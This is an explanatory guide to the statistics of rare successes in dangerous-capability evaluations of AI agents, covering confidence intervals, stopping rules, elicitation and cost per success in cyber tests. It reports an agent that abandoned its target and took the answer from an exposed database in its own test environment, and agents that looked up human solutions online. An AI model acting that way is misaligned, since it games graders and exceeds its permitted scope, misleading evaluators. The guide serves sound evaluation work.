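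In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) split a rare event into a series of more likely ones. This is much like using milestones, except that the thresholds are chosen automatically. They tested models with one to four layers on events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Their method often beat the best existing one when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. The existing method could do better when underestimates counted more, because its estimates tended to be too high. An evaluator testing for a dangerous ability might prefer overestimates.

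### Forecasting from many prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of prompts to predict how a model will behave on a much larger set. For each prompt, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but a few are much higher, and a larger set of prompts will probably contain some that are higher still.

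They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for the highest scores

ln(share of prompts with a higher score) = a × score + b

One method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores and extends it to rarer prompts. Suppose the top 1% of prompts have a probability of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has gone from −6 to −4, shrinking in size by a third. Extending the line shrinks it by another third for each tenfold increase in prompts, so the best prompt in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the best in 100,000 about 1.7%.

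In tests on 19 dangerous substances, the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 prompts to predict 90,000. Overall, 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Because the line depends on only ten prompts, a different sample can change the forecast considerably.

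The method Jones and colleagues use does not help an evaluator with 200 failures on one task. It extrapolates across prompts with different probabilities, whereas repeated trials of one task all have the same success rate. It also fits a line to measured probabilities above zero, and 200 failures provide none. In most of their tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a specific text directly from the model, so they could measure a probability of one in a million without running a million trials. An evaluator cannot calculate an agent's success rate this way, because the agent can complete a task through countless sequences of actions.

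The method could help an evaluator estimate how well the best of many prompts would work, but they would first need a few prompts with measurable success rates. Kazdan and colleagues' method has a similar limit because it extrapolates from successes on other tasks. It also requires each attempt to start fresh, so it doesn't work for agents that learn from earlier failures.

### Changing the agent

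Sometimes the agent fails because its token limit is too low. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the institute's simulated corporate network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, all 200 trials would have failed, and 3,000 probably would have too. The upper bound on the success rate would be correct for that limit, but it would be a poor guide to how often an attacker who can use more tokens would succeed.

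A larger budget doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within the usual budget. So the evaluator should check how many of the 200 trials reached the budget limit. If most ended earlier, the prompt or tools are a more likely cause of the failures than the budget.

The number of answers an agent may submit per trial also matters. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let agents submit up to 999. In one version of the test, the agent learned after each submission whether it was correct, and the trial ended at the first correct answer. Repeated submissions improved results on every benchmark where the researchers made the comparison. But success in such a trial doesn't show that the agent would be likely to succeed with a single answer. If each answer independently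 had a 0.1% chance of being right, a trial allowing 999 answers would succeed 63% of the time.

According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, better prompts and tools can help as much as five to 20 times more training compute. The protocol calls for a baseline, a pilot study and a record of changes that failed as well as those that worked. METR (2024) advises evaluators to improve the agent on a set of development tasks and then test it on separate ones. An evaluator who instead keeps rewriting the prompt for the unsolved task can unintentionally add hints about the solution, and a success may then show only that the agent can follow them.

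METR also asks evaluators to explain every failed run. One acceptable explanation is that the agent really lacks an ability and that attempts to fix this on the development tasks didn't work. Another is that the failure remained after the evaluator addressed the five biggest causes of failure on those tasks.

The evaluator has to count the changed agent's trials separately, as with a change after the first 20 trials. Suppose a new prompt produces two successes in 20 trials. Pooling these with the 200 earlier failures gives a rate of two in 220, or 0.9%, but the new agent's observed rate is 10%, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 1.2–31.7%.

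A success after a change doesn't prove that the change helped. If the new prompt made no difference and exactly one of the 220 trials succeeded, the chance of that success falling among the last 20 would be 9%. With exactly two successes, the chance of both falling among the last 20 would be 0.8%, so seeing both there is much stronger evidence for the new prompt.

That calculation assumes the evaluator tried only one new prompt. If they try ten, with 20 trials each, and the true success rate is 1% with every prompt, there is an 87% chance that at least one prompt produces a success. Any prompt that does will have an observed success rate of at least 5%. The same problem arose with Nguyen's unsolved coding tasks. To measure the best prompt's success rate, the evaluator has to keep that prompt unchanged and run new trials.

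## Reporting a low success rate and its cost

Irregular reports a 4.16% success rate on its network challenge but not the number of runs. That rate could come from one success in 24 runs or ten in 240. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.1–21.1% for 24 runs and 2.0–7.5% for 240, so readers can't tell how much to rely on the reported rate.

### A minimum record

For each task, an evaluator should publish at least the eight items below. The entries describe an invented test that used the stopped extension, in which trials cost $10 on average and the agent first succeeded on trial 137.

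| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Successes | 1 |
| Trials | 137, plus 4 invalid runs (server faults) |
| Stopping rule | 20 trials, then continue to the first verified success |
| Cap | 200 trials |
| Interval and method | 0.02–4.0%, 95% Clopper–Pearson |
| Budget per trial | 50 million tokens |
| Total spend | $1,410, of which $40 went on invalid runs |
| Verification | A reviewer read the transcript and replayed the actions |

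Readers can use the number of successes and trials to calculate a different interval if they prefer one. They can tell from the stopping rule whether the observed rate is biased, and from the cap whether "unsolved" means the same for two agents. Publishing the result of every trial in order is even better, because readers can then average the first 20 trials of each task, or work out how many tasks the agent had solved by trial 50.

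A report should count refusals separately from other failures. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran several models three times on each of 39 Cybench challenges, for 117 runs per model. Claude Fable 5 refused every run, so its success rate was 0%. The researchers attribute this to a policy filter and don't treat it as evidence about the model's ability. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4%, but it refused 106 runs and solved all of the other 11. It scored 87.2% when the researchers retested it after OpenAI had verified their account.

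Kassianik and colleagues also counted failures of the model provider's service as failed runs. Six such failures lowered MiniMax M3's success rate from about 81% to 76.5%. Either choice is defensible, since a user also suffers when the service fails, but readers need the number of service failures to convert one rate into the other.

The entry on verification should say who checked the successes and how. In Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, one agent gave up on its target website and explored its own test environment. It found a database of information about the running agents, which had been left open by mistake, and took the secret text from there. An automatic grader that checks only the text would record a success.

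### Model sentences

The table gives a misleading and a better sentence for four results. The better sentences assume the evaluator has also published the full record.

| Result | Misleading | Better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | "The agent cannot do this task." | "The agent failed all 20 planned trials. Its success rate could be as high as 16.8% (95% Clopper–Pearson interval 0–16.8%)." |
| 0 of 200 | "Extensive testing has ruled out this ability." | "The agent failed all 200 trials, the most the plan allowed, at a total cost of $2,000. With these tools and 50 million tokens per trial, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 0–1.8%." |
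| 3 of 200 | "The agent solved the task." | "The agent succeeded in 3 of 200 trials, a number fixed in advance. The observed rate is 1.5% (95% Clopper–Pearson interval 0.3–4.3%), and a reviewer confirmed all three successes." |
| First success on trial 137 | "The agent succeeds once in 137 attempts." | "The agent can do the task. Its first verified success came on trial 137, where testing stopped as planned (cap 200). The success rate is very uncertain (95% Clopper–Pearson interval 0.02–4.0%)." |

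Calling a task "solved" after three successes in 200 trials is accurate, but many readers will take it to mean that the agent usually succeeds. If readers care about retries, the evaluator can add the usual estimate of pass@20, which is 27% in this case.

When testing stops at the first success, reporting "once in 137 attempts" presents a number that depends largely on luck as a measurement of the success rate. If the true rate is 1% and the number of trials isn't capped, the first success comes between trial 3 and about trial 367 in 95% of tests. It is better to report first that the agent can do the task, because that is what the test has established.

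### A zero-width interval on METR's graph

METR's August 2025 *Research Update* contains an example of a misleading zero. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. Automatic tests written by the people who had originally done the work passed 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR then picked one run per task at random and reviewed 15 of them by hand. The reviewers judged that none of the 15 produced code the project could accept without substantial extra work.

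The original graph showed a confidence interval of [0, 0] for this result. On August 13 METR replaced the graph and noted that the interval was incorrect. METR doesn't explain the error, but both the Wald formula and the bootstrap produce [0, 0] when every run fails. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 0 of 15 is 0–21.8%.

Each of the 15 tasks had only one reviewed run, so the interval is for the average success rate over similar tasks. For any single task, one failure is compatible with a success rate of up to 97.5%. The interval is probably also too narrow, because the tasks came from only two projects with their own strict standards.

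METR's main claim is that automatic tests overestimate how useful an agent's code is. Only four of the 15 reviewed attempts passed the tests, and none of those four was acceptable. With so small a sample, up to 60% of the attempts that pass could still be acceptable. The review notes are stronger evidence than the counts. All 15 attempts had at least three of the five kinds of problem that the reviewers looked for, such as missing tests or documentation. The reviewers estimated that even the four that passed would take a person an average of 26 minutes each to fix. When no attempt succeeds, a measure of how far each one fell short can be more informative than a success rate of zero.

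METR also found that in several runs the agent had looked up the human solution online. METR excluded those runs but doesn't report how many there were. A minimum record would include that number.

### Expected cost per success

In December 2025, Irregular proposed reporting the expected cost per success alongside the success rate. This is the total cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. On the challenge with a misused cryptographic scheme, runs cost $3.81 on average and 1.7% succeeded, so the cost per success is $3.81/0.017, or $224. On the network challenge, the cost was $40.18 per run and 4.16% succeeded, so the cost per success is about $965.

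Irregular intends the measure for attackers who can retry cheaply and choose among many targets. Irregular considers an operation costing $100 or even $1,000 affordable for groups with limited resources. If such a group can afford the cost, it argues, evaluators should treat the challenge as practically solved.

Cost per success can also change how models compare. On *CWE-bench*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded more often than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but at the average prices and success rates given earlier, a success cost about $6 with GPT-6 Astra and 7 cents with DeepSeek.

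The expected cost per success can be much higher than the average cost of a successful run. On the network challenge, the first was $965 and the second only $7.15, because failed runs often continue to the step limit. The $965 therefore depends on where the evaluator set that limit, which was 1,000 steps for this challenge and 100 for the cryptographic one. If no successful run cost more than $10, an attacker could abandon every run at $10 and pay at most $240 per success.

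An attacker can't count on succeeding after spending the expected cost. At a 1.7% success rate, the expected cost of $224 pays for about 59 runs, which have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. A 50% chance costs about $160, and a 95% chance costs about $670.

Irregular accepts that cost matters less when a failure can expose the attacker, and it lists three other limits:

- Costs differ between attackers. A skilled group may build cheaper tools than the evaluator's, while a less skilled one may be unable to reproduce the evaluator's set-up at all.
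- Prices fall. A challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, so evaluators should report token counts as well as dollars.
- Test environments usually lack the defences of a live system, which affect the cost of a success as well as the chance of one.

Wiz Research and Irregular add that the figure leaves out the cost of developing an agent, adapting it to a target and paying people to supervise it. Kassianik and colleagues likewise exclude servers, storage and human analysts' time.

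Human time can be the largest cost when a success is hard to recognise. Suppose an agent writes reports of software flaws at $1 per run, 1% of the reports are correct, and an expert needs $10 worth of time to check each one. On average, each correct report costs $100 in model runs and $1,000 in checking, for a total of $1,100. An attacker avoids the checking cost if it is obvious whether a break-in worked.

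### The uncertainty in a cost

Irregular gives each cost per success as a single figure. If the 4.16% success rate on the network challenge was one success in 24 runs, dividing the average cost per run, $40.18, by the ends of the Clopper–Pearson interval gives a range from about $190 to $38,000. If it was ten in 240, the range is about $530 to $2,000. With one success in 24, the evaluator couldn't tell whether a group with $1,000 could afford the attack. These ranges treat the average cost per run as known, so the full uncertainty is somewhat larger.

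Stopping at the first success inflates the estimated success rate, but without a cap it gives an unbiased estimate of the expected cost per success, because N, the number of trials it takes, averages 1/p. The estimate is very imprecise, though, because the standard deviation of N is

√(1 − p) / p

For p = 1%, N has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 99.5. In the invented test above, the 137 valid trials cost $1,370, and the Clopper–Pearson interval corresponds to a cost of about $250 to $54,000 per success.

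Running trials until several successes occur makes the estimate more precise. If the rth success comes on trial N, then N/r is an unbiased estimate of the average number of trials per success, with a relative standard deviation of √((1 − p)/r). When successes are rare, the relative standard deviation is about 58% with three successes and 32% with ten.

A cap removes this advantage if the evaluator leaves out tests that never succeeded. With a 1% success rate and a cap of 200, successful tests take only 69 trials on average, so their average cost is almost a third below the true cost per success. The evaluator can fix this by dividing the total cost of all tests, including the unsuccessful ones, by the number of successes. Over many tests of the same task, the result approaches the correct cost of 100 trials per success.

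With a fixed number of trials, the cost per success is undefined if no trial succeeds. At a 1% success rate, this happens in 13% of 200-trial tests. In tests with at least one success, the measured number of trials per success averages 115, above the true value of 100. No formula can remove this bias at every success rate p when the number of trials is fixed, because the average of any estimate is a polynomial in p. That average stays finite as p approaches zero, while the true number of trials per success, 1/p, grows without limit.

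A model that refuses most tasks can also look cheap when measured by cost per success, because a refusal uses few tokens. In Kassianik and colleagues' table, GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest cost per solved challenge, $0.42, although it solved only 9.4%. Its cost is low mostly because it attempted few challenges and its refusals cost little.

Readers also have to check that the cost and the number of successes cover the same runs. Kassianik and colleagues divide the cost of each model's runs by the average number of challenges solved per pass through the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8's runs cost $94.58, but one pass of 39 runs, each limited to $2.10, should cost no more than $81.90. The $94.58 therefore seems to cover all three passes. If so, the table's $3.18 per solved challenge is three times the cost per successful run, about $1.06.

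### What to report for an unsolved task

When no trial succeeds, the evaluator can't calculate a cost per success but can report the total spend and a lower bound on that cost. Irregular recommends reporting the spend, including any money spent on tools or human help for the model. It notes that an interval is possible for unsolved tasks but doesn't calculate one.

By the rule of three, the upper bound on the success rate after n failures is about 3/n. If each trial costs c dollars, the expected cost per success is c/p, so with 95% confidence it is at least

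c / (3/n) = nc/3

The total spend is nc, so the lower bound is about a third of it. An evaluator who has paid $2,000 for 200 failures can report that a success costs at least about $670 on average. A successful run may be cheaper than a failed one, but this lowers the bound by at most the price of one run.

Irregular compares a task unsolved after $10,000 with one abandoned after $2. The lower bounds on the expected cost per success are about $3,300 and 67 cents. Neither cost has an upper bound, since the agent may be unable to do the task at all.

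An evaluator can use the same formula to set a budget. To show that a success costs more than $1,000 on average, they have to spend about $3,000 without a success. To show that an attacker with $1,000 has less than an even chance of succeeding, they have to spend about $4,300 without a success, using the earlier standard of 4.3 trials per attempt. Both figures hold only if the attacker is no more efficient than the evaluator. Irregular advises adding a buffer for attackers with better tools. If an attacker might succeed at a tenth of the evaluator's cost, the evaluator has to spend ten times as much.

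Published results often omit the cost of the runs. Wiz Research and Irregular tested three models on ten web security challenges and gave an approximate cost per success for the nine that the models solved. They left the cost blank for the tenth, which required searching public code for leaked passwords. The real flaw that inspired this challenge had earned its finder a $12,000 reward. It would take about $36,000 of failed runs to show that an agent's average cost per success is higher than that reward.

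### Counts and costs in system cards

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes GPT-5.2's abilities and safety tests, includes Irregular's figures for the average cost per success. These were $10.80 for finding and exploiting software flaws, $3.70 for simulated network attacks and $12.90 for avoiding detection. The averages leave out money spent on challenges the model never solved, so they understate the cost of succeeding across the whole set.

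The same card reports tests on nine practice networks as pass or fail, where a pass means at least one success in 16 trials. A pass could therefore mean a success rate of 5% or 100%, and a fail is compatible with a rate of up to 20.6%. GPT-5.2 failed one network that an earlier model had passed. That could easily be chance, since two models that both succeed 5% of the time would get different results 49% of the time. The table could have given the number of successes out of 16 in the same space.

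OpenAI warns readers that its bootstrap intervals can be too narrow when a task's success rate is close to 0% or 100% and there are few attempts. The same problem affected METR's graph, and an exact interval would have avoided it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more counts but less information about cost. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved nine of ten longer scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. Reporting both figures is good practice because it shows readers that Astra still failed often on some of the scenarios it solved.

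OpenAI reports the cost of a success only as a ratio, roughly a third of the cost with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. That ratio compares token use, and without a dollar figure nobody can compare it with an attacker's budget. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives no dollar figure either. It reports that successful runs were much cheaper, but doesn't make clear whether that includes the cost of failed runs.

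Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. The two documents don't give the number of trials on these challenges or the money spent on them. If Astra had one trial on each, its average success rate on such challenges could still be up to 41%. If it had 20 trials on each, its success rate on any single challenge could still be up to 16.8%.

The card reports token use better in a test of taking apart compiled programs. A program counts as solved if any of four trials succeeds, and OpenAI adds up the tokens from all four. Astra solved 99.2% of the programs with about a quarter of the output tokens that GPT-5.6 Sol used to solve 68.7%. Reporting the same score with the tokens from only one trial would have understated token use by a factor of four.

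A count of trials can also mislead readers who assume that every trial repeated the same task. According to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, one test of attacks on the Firefox browser had 250 trials, five on each of 50 kinds of crash. If all five trials on one kind failed, the success rate for that kind could still be as high as 52%.

OpenAI's experts also asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser. It first succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. After another 12 hours, Astra had a working attack on the official release. The check made the finding much stronger, but OpenAI doesn't report the number of attempts or their cost, so readers can't tell how often Astra would succeed or how much an attacker would have to spend.
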